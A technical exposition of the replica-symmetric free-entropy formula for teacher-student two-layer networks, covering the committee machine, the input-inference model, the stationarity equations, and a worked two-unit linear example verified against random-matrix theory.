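# The replica-symmetric formula for the free entropy of random two-layer networks: derivation, proofs and gaps

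## What is being computed: two random two-layer models and their free entropy

The free entropy of a neural network model measures how much a set of examples reveals about the hidden quantities that produced them. The term and the main method for computing it come from statistical physics. Physicists developed the method for spin glasses (magnetic materials whose atoms interact with random strengths). For a network with thousands of random weights, the free entropy is defined by an integral over thousands of variables. The replica-symmetric formula replaces that integral with an optimisation over a few numbers or small matrices. The solution gives the lowest error any learner can reach on the model.

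Here the data and the weights come from stated random distributions, and the aim is to compute the exact error on typical data. The results hold only for those distributions, whereas classical learning theory bounds the error in the worst case over data distributions.

### The teacher-student model

In a teacher-student model, one network (the teacher) has random weights and generates labels for random inputs. The student is any procedure that uses the inputs and labels to estimate the teacher's weights or to predict the teacher's label on a new input.

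The weight-learning model is the version with a hidden layer of fixed size. Aubin, Maillard and colleagues (2018), in *The committee machine*, set it up as follows. There are $m$ examples. Each is a vector $X_\mu$ of $n$ independent standard Gaussian numbers. The teacher has $K$ hidden units, and its first-layer weights form an $n \times K$ matrix $W^*$. Each row $W_i^*$, which holds the $K$ weights attached to input coordinate $i$, comes independently from a distribution $P_0$, the prior. The $K$ hidden units then receive the inputs

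$$h_\mu = \frac{1}{\sqrt n}\, X_\mu W^* \in \mathbb{R}^K ,$$

and the label $Y_\mu$ comes from a conditional distribution $P_{\rm out}(\cdot \mid h_\mu)$, the output channel. The factor $1/\sqrt n$ keeps each hidden unit's input of order one however large $n$ becomes. The channel contains everything that happens after the first layer: the activation functions, the second-layer weights (which are fixed, and which the student knows) and any noise.

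Two choices of channel recur throughout the literature. In the committee machine, each hidden unit votes $+1$ or $-1$ according to the sign of its input, and the label is the sign of the total:

$$Y_\mu = \mathrm{sign}\Big[\sum_{l=1}^K \mathrm{sign}(h_{\mu l})\Big].$$

With three hidden units, two positive votes outweigh one negative vote. In the parity machine the label is the product of the votes, so it is $+1$ exactly when an even number of units vote $-1$. In both machines, swapping two hidden units does not change any label, so the examples can determine the weights only up to the order of the units.

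Proofs usually add a small Gaussian noise of variance $\Delta$ to each label, because without it the free entropy in general has no limit. When the labels take discrete values, as in the two machines above, $\Delta$ can be zero.

### Posterior, partition function, free entropy

Given the data, Bayes' rule assigns a probability to every candidate weight matrix $w$. This is the posterior distribution:

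$$P(w \mid X, Y) = \frac{1}{\mathcal{Z}_n} \prod_{i=1}^n P_0(w_i) \prod_{\mu=1}^m P_{\rm out}\Big(Y_\mu \,\Big|\, \tfrac{1}{\sqrt n} X_\mu w\Big).$$

The normalising constant $\mathcal{Z}_n$ is the partition function, the integral of the two products over all $nK$ weights. The free entropy is its expected logarithm per input dimension,

$$f_n = \frac{1}{n}\, \mathbb{E} \ln \mathcal{Z}_n ,$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the teacher's weights, the inputs and the labels.

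When the labels are noiseless, the channel equals one if $w$ reproduces the label and zero otherwise, so $\mathcal{Z}_n$ is the prior probability of the set of weights that fit every example. Each informative example removes some fraction of that set, so the probability shrinks exponentially in the number of examples, and its logarithm divided by $n$ stays finite. The average over data sets is taken after the logarithm because a few unusual data sets can dominate the average of $\mathcal{Z}_n$ itself, whereas the logarithm reflects typical ones. For a single hidden unit, *Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (Barbier, Krzakala and colleagues, 2017) proves that $\frac1n \ln \mathcal{Z}_n$ on one random data set converges in probability to the limit of $f_n$, so a single large data set typically gives nearly the same value as the average.

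If we write the product of channel terms as $e^{-\mathcal{H}(w)}$, the posterior becomes the distribution of a physical system with energy $\mathcal{H}$. The weights correspond to the atoms' magnetic moments, and the examples to the random interactions.

### The Bayes-optimal student

A Bayes-optimal student knows the architecture, the noise level and the weight distribution, and lacks only the weights, so they can write down the posterior above exactly. Students with less knowledge do no better on average, so the Bayes-optimal error is a lower bound on their average error, including when they train by gradient descent.

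Bayes-optimality also brings a symmetry that most of the later proofs use, the Nishimori identity. Draw the weights and then the data, or draw the data and then the weights from the posterior: the joint distribution is the same. Inside an expectation, the true $W^*$ is therefore interchangeable with a fresh posterior sample. The overlap between a posterior sample $w$ and the truth is the $K \times K$ matrix

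$$Q = \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n W_i^* w_i^{\mathsf T},$$

and angle brackets $\langle\,\cdot\,\rangle$ denote an average over the posterior. The estimate of the weights with the least mean-square error is the posterior mean $\langle w \rangle$. Expanding its error produces cross terms between $W^*$ and $\langle w\rangle$, and the identity turns them into products of $\langle w\rangle$ with itself. What remains is

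$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \mathbb{E}\big[(W_i^*-\langle w_i\rangle)(W_i^*-\langle w_i\rangle)^{\mathsf T}\big] = \rho - \mathbb{E}\langle Q\rangle, \qquad \rho = \mathbb{E}[W_1^* W_1^{*\mathsf T}].$$

The average overlap and the minimum error on the weights therefore determine each other. Aubin and colleagues show by the same algebra that a student who labels a new input using one random sample from the posterior makes exactly twice the mean-square error of a student who averages the prediction over the posterior.

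### The input-inference model

With a single layer, the model is $Y_\mu \sim P_{\rm out}(\cdot \mid [\Phi x^*]_\mu/\sqrt n)$, where the random matrix $\Phi$ is known and the vector $x^*$ is unknown. We can read $\Phi$ as the data and $x^*$ as the weights, or $\Phi$ as the weights and $x^*$ as an input to be recovered from the output. The mathematics is the same for both readings, but adding a second layer leads to a different model for each.

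Gabrié, Manoel and colleagues (2018), in *Entropy and mutual information in models of deep neural networks*, treat the case where the input is unknown. The input $x^*$ has $n$ coordinates drawn independently from $P_0$. Two weight matrices $W_1$ (of size $n_1 \times n$) and $W_2$ (of size $m \times n_1$) have independent standard Gaussian entries, and the student knows both. The hidden layer and the output are

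$$t = \varphi_1\Big(\frac{W_1 x^*}{\sqrt n}, A_1\Big), \qquad Y = \varphi_2\Big(\frac{W_2\, t}{\sqrt{n_1}}, A_2\Big) + \sqrt{\Delta}\, Z,$$

where the activation functions act on each coordinate separately, $A_1$ and $A_2$ are random noise inside the layers, and $Z$ is standard Gaussian noise. All three layers grow together, with $n_1/n \to \alpha_1$ and $m/n_1 \to \alpha_2$, so that $m/n \to \alpha = \alpha_1\alpha_2$. The student's task is to recover $x^*$ from $Y$. The partition function is now an integral over candidate inputs and hidden noise:

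$$\mathcal{Z}_n = \int dP_0(x)\, dP_{A_1}(a_1) \prod_{\mu=1}^m P_{{\rm out},2}\Big(Y_\mu \,\Big|\, \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{n_1}}\big[W_2\,\varphi_1\big(\tfrac{W_1 x}{\sqrt n}, a_1\big)\big]_\mu\Big),$$

where $P_{{\rm out},2}$ is the channel that $\varphi_2$ and the final noise define. The free entropy is again $\frac1n \mathbb{E}\ln \mathcal{Z}_n$. Gabrié and colleagues wanted it because it gives the entropy of a layer's activity, which they used to test claims that networks compress information about their inputs during training.

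The literature calls both models "two-layer", so their theorems are easy to confuse, but they differ in the unknowns, the shape of the network and the level of certainty.

| | Weight-learning model | Input-inference model |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown | $K$ weight vectors of length $n$ | one input vector of length $n$ |
| Known | Gaussian inputs, labels, second layer | both Gaussian weight matrices, output |
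| Hidden layer | $K$ units, fixed as $n$ grows | $n_1$ units, in proportion to $n$ |
| Meaning of $m$ | number of examples | number of output units |
| Overlap | one $K \times K$ matrix | one number for the input, one for the hidden layer |
| Limit of the free entropy | Aubin and colleagues: a theorem under an unproved inequality for $K>1$ | Gabrié and colleagues: a theorem with no unproved inequality |

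Both theorems also assume standard regularity conditions on the prior, the activations and the random matrices. Neither covers the harder problem of a student who must learn weights when the hidden layer grows with the input.

### From free entropy to information and error

The free entropy matters because it can be used to compute the mutual information between the unknowns and the labels, which measures how much seeing one reduces uncertainty about the other on average. For the weight-learning model, the derivation takes three steps.

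First, $\mathcal{Z}_n$ is the probability density of the labels given the inputs, because the integral sums over every way the weights could have produced them. Hence $f_n = -\frac1n H(Y \mid X)$, where $H$ is the entropy. Second, the mutual information is the difference of two entropies:

$$I(W^*; Y \mid X) = H(Y \mid X) - H(Y \mid W^*, X).$$

Third, once the weights are known the labels are independent of one another, so the last term is $m$ times the entropy of one label. Dividing by $n$ gives

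$$\frac1n I(W^*;Y\mid X) = \alpha\, \mathbb{E}\ln P_{\rm out}\Big(Y_1 \,\Big|\, \tfrac{1}{\sqrt n}X_1W^*\Big) - f_n , \qquad \alpha = \frac mn .$$

Barbier and colleagues write out this calculation for $K=1$, and it carries over to any fixed $K$. The expected log-likelihood is easy to compute, so the only difficulty is computing $f_n$. As $n$ grows, the hidden units' inputs become jointly Gaussian with covariance $\rho$, which reduces the expected log-likelihood to an integral over $K$ variables and the label. For a deterministic network with Gaussian label noise, it equals $-\frac12\ln(2\pi e\Delta)$. The identity also holds for the input-inference model if one counts the hidden noise $A_1$ among the unknowns.

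In a noiseless committee machine with an odd number of units, the weights determine the labels, so the log-likelihood term in the identity vanishes and the information per dimension is $-f_n$. Each $\pm1$ label carries at most $\ln 2$ of information, so $-f_n \le \alpha \ln 2$. If the weights are also $\pm1$, each weight carries at most $\ln 2$, a limit that *Statistical physics of deep learning* (2025) also notes for multi-layer networks. Learning all the weights exactly therefore takes $K \ln 2$ of information per input dimension, which requires at least $Kn$ examples. The number needed can be higher, and for $K=1$ the jump to perfect learning comes at $\alpha \approx 1.249$, according to Barbier and colleagues.

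Derivatives of the free entropy give the errors. Suppose the student also receives a faint noisy copy of each row of weights, $Y'_i = \epsilon^{1/2} W_i^* + Z'_i$, where $\epsilon$ is a small positive $K\times K$ matrix and $Z_i'$ is standard Gaussian noise. For Gaussian observations of this kind, the derivative of the mutual information with respect to signal strength is half the minimum mean-square error. This is the I-MMSE theorem of Guo, Shamai and Verdú. Applied here, it gives

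$$\nabla_\epsilon f_n = -\tfrac12\big(\rho - \mathbb{E}\langle Q\rangle\big),$$

and the right-hand side is the error matrix from the previous derivation, times $-\frac12$. The faint copy also does some work of its own. Without it, the interchangeability of the hidden units would force the posterior means of all $K$ weight vectors to coincide, and the error on individual weights would say little about what the student has learned. A similar problem arises with one unit when the label depends only on $|h|$. The posterior mean is then zero for symmetric weights however many examples there are, and Barbier and colleagues measure the error on the products $x_i^* x_j^*$ instead.

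By the chain rule for entropy, one more example changes $n f_n$ by minus the entropy of the new label given all the previous data, so the derivative of the free entropy with respect to $\alpha$ is minus the remaining uncertainty about the next label. Barbier and colleagues use the I-MMSE theorem in a related way to obtain the optimal mean-square prediction error. For students who are not Bayesian, *Generalization performance of narrow one-hidden layer networks in the teacher-student setting* (2025) weights each candidate network by $e^{-\beta \times \text{loss}}$, with $\beta$ an inverse temperature, and recovers the training loss and the generalisation error from derivatives of the corresponding free entropy.

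### The high-dimensional limit, and why brute force fails

The formula describes the limit in which $n$ and $m$ go to infinity while the sample ratio $\alpha$ stays fixed. The weight-learning model has $nK$ unknowns and each label carries limited information, so a student needs a number of examples proportional to $n$ to learn a fixed fraction of the information about the weights.

At finite size, computing $\mathcal{Z}_n$ directly is infeasible because every label depends on all the weights, so the integral does not split into smaller ones. Aubin and colleagues ran their learning algorithm on networks with $n = 10^4$ and $K=2$. With $\pm1$ weights, the partition function of such a network is a sum of $2^{20000}$ terms. Random sampling does not help either, since with noiseless labels and a free entropy of $-0.5$, a weight matrix drawn from the prior would fit all the examples with a probability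 of about $e^{-5000}$. More generally, Aubin (2020) notes in *Mean-field methods and algorithmic perspectives for high-dimensional machine learning* that exact solutions are mostly unknown for networks of this size and numerical computation is ruled out.

Gabrié and colleagues point out that computing the entropy is in most cases #P-complete, among the hardest counting problems, even when the distribution is fully known. They also tested two general-purpose sample-based estimators on random two-layer networks with 1,000 units in each layer. In linear networks, where the exact entropy can be computed, the estimates followed its trend but were too high. In networks of rectified linear units, which output zero for any negative input, the estimated entropy grew with the size of the weights as fast as in a linear network, while the replica formula gave half that slope.

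### Conventions

Many physics papers use the free energy, which is minus the free entropy in the convention used here. Changing the sign swaps maxima and minima, so a "sup inf" in one paper can match an "inf sup" in another. Gabrié and colleagues state their main result for the entropy of a layer, which is also minus the free entropy, so they take a minimum.

The normalisation also varies. *Statistical mechanics of extensive-width Bayesian neural networks near interpolation* (2025) defines the free entropy per example. Multiplying this value by $n/d$, where $n$ is the number of examples and $d$ is the input dimension, converts it to the normalisation used here.

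Logarithms are natural. The symbol $q$ stands for a candidate value of the overlap, and $r$ for its conjugate, which acts as the signal strength in a small auxiliary problem. The replica-symmetric potential $f_{\rm RS}(q,r)$ is the explicit function whose optimum is the predicted limit of $f_n$.

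## The formula for learning the weights of a few hidden units

For the weight-learning model with $K$ hidden units, the free entropy has the limit

$$\lim_{n\to\infty} f_n = \sup_{r\succeq 0}\ \inf_{0\preceq q\preceq \rho} f_{\rm RS}(q,r), \qquad f_{\rm RS}(q,r) = \alpha\, \Psi_{P_{\rm out}}(q;\rho) + \psi_{P_0}(r) - \tfrac12 \mathrm{Tr}(rq),$$

as $n$ and $m$ grow with $\alpha = m/n$ and $K$ fixed. The variables $q$ and $r$ are symmetric $K\times K$ matrices. The notation $r \succeq 0$ means that $r$ has no negative eigenvalue, and $q \preceq \rho$ means that $\rho - q$ has none, where $\rho$ is the second-moment matrix of the prior. With one hidden unit, $q$ is a number between $0$ and $\rho$, and $r$ is a number of at least zero.

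The formula comes from the replica method, which H. Schwarze applied to the committee machine in 1993. Barbier and colleagues prove it for $K=1$, and Aubin and colleagues prove it for larger $K$, assuming a certain inequality holds.

The function $\psi$ depends only on the prior, and $\Psi$ depends on the output channel and $\rho$. Each is the free entropy of a small estimation problem with $K$ unknowns.

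### The weight problem and the label problem

The weight problem concerns one row of weights, $W_0$, which has $K$ entries and comes from the prior. The student sees a noisy copy of it,

$$Y_0 = r^{1/2} W_0 + Z_0,$$

where $Z_0$ is standard Gaussian noise. The matrix $r$ sets the signal strength. At $r=0$ the copy is pure noise, and a large eigenvalue of $r$ means that the student sees the weights clearly along the corresponding direction. The free entropy of this problem is

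$$\psi_{P_0}(r) = \mathbb{E} \ln \int dP_0(w)\, \exp\Big( Y_0^{\mathsf T} r^{1/2} w - \tfrac12 w^{\mathsf T} r w\Big).$$

This expression omits a factor that does not depend on $w$, so $\psi_{P_0}(0)=0$. The mutual information between the row and its noisy copy is $\frac12\mathrm{Tr}(r\rho) - \psi_{P_0}(r)$.

The integral is easy to compute for common priors. For Gaussian weights with identity covariance, $\psi(r) = \frac12 \mathrm{Tr}\, r - \frac12 \ln\det(I + r)$. For a single unit with $\pm1$ weights, $\psi(r) = \mathbb{E}\ln\cosh(r + \sqrt r Z) - \frac r2$, where $Z$ is standard Gaussian.

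The label problem concerns one example. Its $K$ hidden inputs are the sum of a part that the student knows and a part that the student does not know:

$$h = q^{1/2} V + (\rho - q)^{1/2} U^* .$$

Both $V$ and $U^*$ are vectors of $K$ independent standard Gaussian numbers. The student knows $V$, sees a label $\widetilde Y \sim P_{\rm out}(\cdot \mid h)$ and tries to recover $U^*$. Whatever $q$ is, $h$ has covariance $\rho$, so $q$ changes only the share of $h$ that the student knows beforehand. The free entropy is

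$$\Psi_{P_{\rm out}}(q;\rho) = \mathbb{E} \ln \int \mathcal{D}u\; P_{\rm out}\big(\widetilde Y \,\big|\, q^{1/2}V + (\rho-q)^{1/2}u\big),$$

where $\mathcal{D}u$ is the standard Gaussian measure on $\mathbb{R}^K$. The integral is the probability of the label for someone who knows only $V$. Hence $\Psi$ equals minus the entropy of the label given $V$, and it rises as $q$ grows.

For a single unit that outputs the sign of its input, with $\rho = 1$, the probability of the label $+1$ is $p = \mathcal{N}\big(\sqrt{q}\,V/\sqrt{1-q}\big)$, where $\mathcal N$ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian. This gives $\Psi = 2\,\mathbb{E}[p\ln p]$, which rises from $-\ln 2$ at $q=0$, where the label is a coin flip, to $0$ at $q=1$, where it is certain. In a committee of three units whose overlap matrix is diagonal, the votes are independent given $V$. If unit $l$ votes $+1$ with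 probability $p_l$, the label is $+1$ with probability $p_1p_2+p_1p_3+p_2p_3-2p_1p_2p_3$, and $\Psi$ follows by averaging over the three Gaussian components of $V$.

The computation grows quickly with $K$, because $q$ and $r$ together have $K(K+1)$ free entries and the averages are $K$-dimensional integrals. When the hidden units are interchangeable, Aubin and colleagues look for solutions in which, for both $q$ and $r$, all diagonal entries are equal and all off-diagonal entries are equal. This leaves two free numbers in each matrix. For $K=2$ they also searched for solutions with unequal diagonal entries and found none.

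### Why the two problems combine this way

The weight problem and the label problem describe the same evidence twice, once as a noisy copy of the weights and once as labels. The term $-\frac12\mathrm{Tr}(rq)$ corrects for the double counting. This is easier to see for the mutual information between the weights and the labels, which the formula turns into

$$\lim_{n\to\infty}\frac1n I(W^*;Y\mid X) = \inf_{r}\ \sup_{q}\ \Big\{ I(W_0;Y_0) + \alpha\, I(U^*;\widetilde Y\mid V) - \tfrac12\mathrm{Tr}\big[r(\rho-q)\big]\Big\}.$$

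Barbier and colleagues write out this version for $K=1$. The first term is the information in the noisy copy. The second is $\alpha$ times $\Psi(\rho;\rho)-\Psi(q;\rho)$, the information in one label about the unknown part of its hidden inputs.

The formula gives the expected result in two simple cases. With no examples, $\alpha=0$ and the infimum over $q$ is at $q=\rho$. This leaves $\psi(r)-\frac12\mathrm{Tr}(r\rho)$, which is minus the information in the noisy copy. Its largest value is zero, at $r=0$, which matches the free entropy when there are no data. For any $\alpha$, setting $r=0$ gives the lower bound $f \ge \alpha\Psi(0;\rho)$, because $\Psi$ is smallest at $q=0$. This bound means that the entropy of $m$ labels is at most $m$ times the entropy of a single label.

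### The stationarity equations

For a fixed $r$, the potential is a convex function of $q$, because $\Psi$ is convex and the trace term is linear. A minimum in the interior of the allowed range therefore lies where the gradient with respect to $q$ vanishes, which gives $r = 2\alpha\nabla\Psi(q;\rho)$. When $r$ changes slightly, the minimising $q$ moves too, but at a minimum this movement has no first-order effect on the value. The gradient of the minimum with respect to $r$ is thus $\nabla\psi(r) - \frac12 q$, and it vanishes at the supremum. The two conditions are

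$$q = 2\nabla\psi_{P_0}(r), \qquad r = 2\alpha\nabla\Psi_{P_{\rm out}}(q;\rho).$$

For $\psi$, the gradient follows from the I-MMSE theorem. The information in the noisy copy is $\frac12\mathrm{Tr}(r\rho)-\psi(r)$, and its gradient is half the error matrix $\rho - \mathbb{E}[\langle w\rangle\langle w\rangle^{\mathsf T}]$, where $\langle w \rangle$ is the posterior mean in the weight problem. Subtracting leaves $\nabla\psi(r) = \frac12\mathbb{E}[\langle w\rangle\langle w\rangle^{\mathsf T}]$. (A lemma in the supplement of Aubin and colleagues has the error matrix here instead, and an extra $K/2$ in the information. Both are slips, since for zero-mean weights the gradient and the information must vanish at $r=0$. The equations in their main text are correct.)

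For $\Psi$, let $\omega = q^{1/2}V$ be the known part of the hidden inputs and let $p(y\mid\omega)$ be the probability of label $y$ given $\omega$. Then $\Psi = \mathbb{E}_\omega\int dy\; p\ln p$. Increasing $q$ has two effects. It widens the distribution of $\omega$, which adds $\frac12\nabla_\omega\nabla_\omega^{\mathsf T}(p\ln p)$ to the derivative, and it reduces the averaging inside $p$, which changes $p$ at the rate $-\frac12\nabla_\omega\nabla_\omega^{\mathsf T}p$. Every term with a second derivative cancels, and the rest is

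$$\nabla\Psi(q;\rho) = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[g g^{\mathsf T}\big], \qquad g = \nabla_\omega \ln p(\widetilde Y\mid\omega).$$

In explicit form, the stationarity equations are therefore

$$q = \mathbb{E}\big[\langle w\rangle\langle w\rangle^{\mathsf T}\big], \qquad r = \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[gg^{\mathsf T}\big].$$

One solves them by guessing $q$, computing $r$ from it, computing a new $q$ from $r$, and repeating until neither changes. The same iteration tracks the accuracy of approximate message passing, the learning algorithm that Aubin and colleagues ran.

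The equations can have several solutions. At each solution, $q$ minimises the potential for the $r$ of that solution, by convexity, so the potential there is at most the supremum in the formula. The solution with the largest potential therefore gives the free entropy, and for $K=1$ Barbier and colleagues prove that this largest value is the limit.

Barbier and colleagues also write the optimisation in the other order, as a supremum over $q$ of an infimum over $r$. The two orders give the same value because $\psi$ and $\Psi$ are both convex. A convex function is the upper envelope of its tangent lines, so $\psi(r)$ is the supremum over $q'$ of $\frac12 rq' - \psi^*(q')$, where $\psi^*(q') = \sup_r[\frac12rq'-\psi(r)]$. Substituting this into the formula gives a joint supremum over $r$ and $q'$. Taking the supremum over $r$ first turns the terms that depend on $r$ into $\alpha\Psi(q')$, since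 $\Psi$ is also the upper envelope of its tangent lines. This leaves $\sup_{q'}[\alpha\Psi(q')-\psi^*(q')]$, which is the formula in the other order.

For Gaussian weights with identity covariance, we can eliminate $r$ by hand. The first stationarity equation becomes $q = r(I+r)^{-1}$, so $r = q(I-q)^{-1}$, and the potential reduces to

$$\tfrac12\mathrm{Tr}\,q + \tfrac12\ln\det(I-q) + \alpha\Psi(q;I).$$

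The first two terms give the free entropy lost by aligning the student's weights with the teacher's, and the last term gives the free entropy gained by predicting the labels better.

### What q and r mean

At the optimum, $q$ is the overlap between a posterior sample and the teacher's weights in the full model. It also measures how well the student can predict the hidden inputs of a new example. If the student replaces each weight by its posterior mean, the predicted hidden inputs $\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\sum_i X_i\langle w_i\rangle$ have covariance $\frac1n\sum_i\langle w_i\rangle\langle w_i\rangle^{\mathsf T}$, which tends to $q$, and the remaining uncertainty has covariance $\rho-q$. This is the same split as between $V$ and $U^*$ in the label problem.

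The matrix $r$ measures how much information all the labels together give about a single row of weights. The vector $g$ is the sensitivity of the label's log-probability to a shift in the hidden inputs, so $\mathbb{E}[gg^{\mathsf T}]$ is the Fisher information of one label about those inputs. Row $i$ of the weights affects the hidden inputs of example $\mu$ only through $X_{\mu i}W_i^*/\sqrt n$, so one label contributes $X_{\mu i}^2/n$ times that Fisher information. The squares average to one, so summing over the $m$ examples gives $\alpha=m/n$ times the Fisher information. The whole data set is as informative about one row as a single noisy copy of that row with signal strength $r$.

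By the same first-order argument as above, the derivative of the limiting free entropy with respect to $\alpha$ is $\Psi(q^*;\rho)$, where $q^*$ is the optimal overlap. This is the contribution of one more example to the free entropy. By the chain rule for entropy, it equals minus the entropy of that example's label when the student knows the hidden inputs to the extent $q^*$.

### From the overlap to the generalisation error

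A new input is Gaussian and independent of the weights, so the inputs it gives to the hidden units of the teacher and of a posterior sample are jointly Gaussian. Their covariance depends only on $\rho$ and the overlap. The error on new examples therefore depends on the weights only through $q^*$.

Write the label as $\varphi(h)$ plus Gaussian noise of variance $\Delta$. The prediction with the least mean-square error is the average of $\varphi$ over the unknown part of the hidden inputs, and its error is

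$$\mathcal{E}(q^*) = \mathbb{E}\big[\varphi(\rho^{1/2}V)^2\big] - \mathbb{E}_V\Big[\Big(\mathbb{E}_U\,\varphi\big(q^{*1/2}V + (\rho-q^*)^{1/2}U\big)\Big)^2\Big] + \Delta .$$

For $K=1$, Barbier and colleagues prove that the Bayes-optimal error converges to this value for all $\alpha$ except a countable set where the optimal $q$ may not be unique. For larger $K$, Aubin and colleagues expect the overlap to converge to $q^*$, based on the replica method. Their rigorous result about the overlap requires giving the student a small amount of extra information about the weights. Their definition of the error also has a factor of one half and omits the label noise $\Delta$.

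Barbier and colleagues point out that inserting the average weights into the network gives a larger mean-square error than averaging the prediction. They add that inserting the average weights is still common practice because most algorithms do not produce the full posterior.

If the labels are $\pm1$ and the goal is to minimize the fraction of mistakes rather than the squared error, the best prediction is the more probable label. For a single sign unit with $\rho=1$, this prediction is wrong with probability $\frac1\pi\arccos\sqrt{q^*}$, while a prediction from a random posterior sample is wrong with probability $\frac1\pi\arccos q^*$. At $q^*=\frac12$, these probabilities are 25% and 33%.

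A large committee machine obeys nearly the same expressions. Suppose the weights have unit variance and the overlap matrix has the symmetric form $q = q_d I + (q_a/K)\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^{\mathsf T}$, where $\mathbf 1$ is the vector of ones. Aubin and colleagues show that as $K$ grows, with $n$ already infinite, $\Psi$ tends to its value for a single sign unit with the overlap

$$\gamma = \tfrac2\pi\big(q_a + \arcsin q_d\big).$$

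Half the mean-square error tends to $\frac1\pi\arccos\gamma$. One Gaussian integral thus replaces the $K$-dimensional ones.

### A worked example: two linear hidden units

Take $K=2$ hidden units with independent standard Gaussian weights, so that $\rho = I$, and labels

$$y = \frac{h_1+h_2}{\sqrt2} + \text{noise},$$

where the noise has variance $\Delta=\frac12$. Let there be as many examples as input dimensions, so $\alpha=1$.

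The label depends on the hidden inputs only along the direction $a = (1,1)/\sqrt2$. For each input coordinate, the sum $(w_{i1}+w_{i2})/\sqrt2$ and the difference $(w_{i1}-w_{i2})/\sqrt2$ are independent standard Gaussian variables. The label does not depend on the difference, so integrating over it contributes a factor of one to the partition function. The model therefore has exactly the same free entropy as a linear model with one unit, at every $n$.

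The formula leads to the same reduction. Let $\bar q = a^{\mathsf T}qa$ be the overlap along $a$. Given the known part of the hidden inputs, the label is Gaussian with variance $1-\bar q+\Delta$, so

$$\Psi(q;I) = -\tfrac12\ln\big[2\pi e\,(1-\bar q+\Delta)\big].$$

Its gradient points along $aa^{\mathsf T}$, so every stationary point has the form $r = \bar r\,aa^{\mathsf T}$ and $q=\bar q\,aa^{\mathsf T}$. The stationarity equations become

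$$\bar q = \frac{\bar r}{1+\bar r}, \qquad \bar r = \frac{\alpha}{1-\bar q+\Delta}.$$

With $\alpha=1$ and $\Delta=\frac12$, substituting the first into the second gives $\bar r^2+\bar r-2=0$. The only positive solution is $\bar r=1$, and then $\bar q=\frac12$. In matrix form,

$$q = \begin{pmatrix}\tfrac14&\tfrac14\\ \tfrac14&\tfrac14\end{pmatrix}, \qquad r = \begin{pmatrix}\tfrac12&\tfrac12\\ \tfrac12&\tfrac12\end{pmatrix}.$$

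All entries of the overlap matrix are equal, so the student's estimates of the two weight vectors coincide. Aubin and colleagues prove that this happens for any output function applied to an equally weighted sum of linear hidden units, however many examples there are.

The potential at this point has three parts:

- $\psi(r) = \frac12 - \frac12\ln2 \approx 0.153$
- $\alpha\Psi(q;I) = -\frac12\ln(2\pi e) \approx -1.419$
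- $-\frac12\mathrm{Tr}(rq) = -\frac14$

The free entropy is their sum, $-\frac14-\frac12\ln(4\pi)\approx-1.516$.

We can also compute the supremum and infimum directly. For each $\bar r$, we find the $\bar q$ that minimises the potential, and the table lists the minimum.

| Signal strength $\bar r$ | Minimising overlap $\bar q$ | Potential |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1.622 |
| 0.5 | 0 | −1.574 |
| 1 | 0.5 | −1.516 |
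| 1.5 | 0.833 | −1.549 |
| 2 | 1 | −1.622 |

The largest value is at $\bar r=1$, as the stationarity equations require. Signal strength along the other direction, $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$, would only lower the potential. If $r$ had an eigenvalue $\lambda$ in that direction, the infimum would be attained at full overlap there, and the net contribution would be $-\frac12\ln(1+\lambda)$.

The mutual information is the expected log-likelihood of the labels minus the free entropy. The first is $-\frac12\ln(2\pi e\Delta) = -\frac12\ln(\pi e)\approx-1.072$, so the weights and the labels share

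$$\ln2-\tfrac14\approx0.443$$

nats per input dimension.

The error matrix $\rho-q$ has $\frac34$ on the diagonal. This is the average of two errors per coordinate: the student estimates the sum of the two weight vectors with error $\frac12$, and learns nothing about their difference, where the error is $1$. On a new example, the student's mean-square error is $1-\bar q=\frac12$ for the noiseless output and $1$ for the noisy label. The generalisation error is $\frac14$ in the convention of Aubin and colleagues.

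For other sample ratios, the error $e=1-\bar q$ solves $e^2+(\alpha+\Delta-1)e-\Delta=0$, which has a single positive root. With $\Delta=\frac12$, the error is about $0.281$ at $\alpha=2$ and $0.137$ at $\alpha=4$. It decreases smoothly with $\alpha$, without the jumps that occur in some non-linear networks.

### Checking the example against a random matrix

For a linear model we can compute the mutual information without the formula. Given the inputs $X$, the labels are jointly Gaussian with covariance $\frac12I+\frac1nXX^{\mathsf T}$, and comparing this with the noise alone gives

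$$\frac1nI(W^*;Y\mid X) = \frac1{2n}\,\mathbb{E}\ln\det\Big(I+\frac2nXX^{\mathsf T}\Big).$$

This is half the average of $\ln(1+2\lambda)$ over the eigenvalues $\lambda$ of the random matrix $XX^{\mathsf T}/n$. For a large square $X$, the eigenvalues follow the Marchenko–Pastur law, which here has the density $\sqrt{x(4-x)}/(2\pi x)$ between $0$ and $4$. Its moments are the Catalan numbers $1, 2, 5, 14,\dots$

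Let $\eta(t)$ be the average of $1/(1+t\lambda)$. Expanding in powers of $t$ gives $\eta = 1-t+2t^2-5t^3+\cdots$. This is the generating function of the Catalan numbers, so $\eta = 1-t\eta^2$. The series converges only for small $t$, but the equation extends to all positive $t$. The derivative of the average of $\ln(1+t\lambda)$ with respect to $t$ is $(1-\eta)/t$, which equals $\eta^2$. Changing variables from $t$ to $\eta$, with $t=(1-\eta)/\eta^2$, turns the integral of $\eta^2$ into an elementary one:

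$$\text{average of }\ln(1+t\lambda) = -2\ln\eta-(1-\eta).$$

At $t=2$, the equation $2\eta^2+\eta-1=0$ gives $\eta=\frac12$. The average is then $2\ln2-\frac12$, and half of it is $\ln2-\frac14$, which matches the formula.

We can also use $\eta$ to check the overlap. The posterior covariance of the summed weights is $(I+\frac2nX^{\mathsf T}X)^{-1}$, and its diagonal entries average to $\eta(2)=\frac12$, which is the error $1-\bar q$ found above.

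An older formula gives the same number. For linear models with Gaussian noise, we can carry out the supremum over $q$ in the information version by hand, which leaves a minimisation over $r$ alone:

$$\min_{r\ge0}\ \Big\{I\big(X_0;\sqrt r\,X_0+Z_0\big)+\frac\alpha2\Big[\ln\frac{\alpha}{r\Delta}+\frac{r\Delta}{\alpha}-1\Big]\Big\}.$$

Here $X_0$ is a single draw from the prior and $Z_0$ is standard Gaussian noise. Guo and Verdú obtained this expression with the replica method, up to the choice of units for the noise. According to *Understanding Phase Transitions via Mutual Information and MMSE* (2019), later work proved it exact when the inputs are independent Gaussians. In the example, the expression in braces is $\frac12\ln(1+r)+\frac12\big[\ln\frac2r+\frac r2-1\big]$. Its minimum, at $r=1$, is $\ln2-\frac14$.

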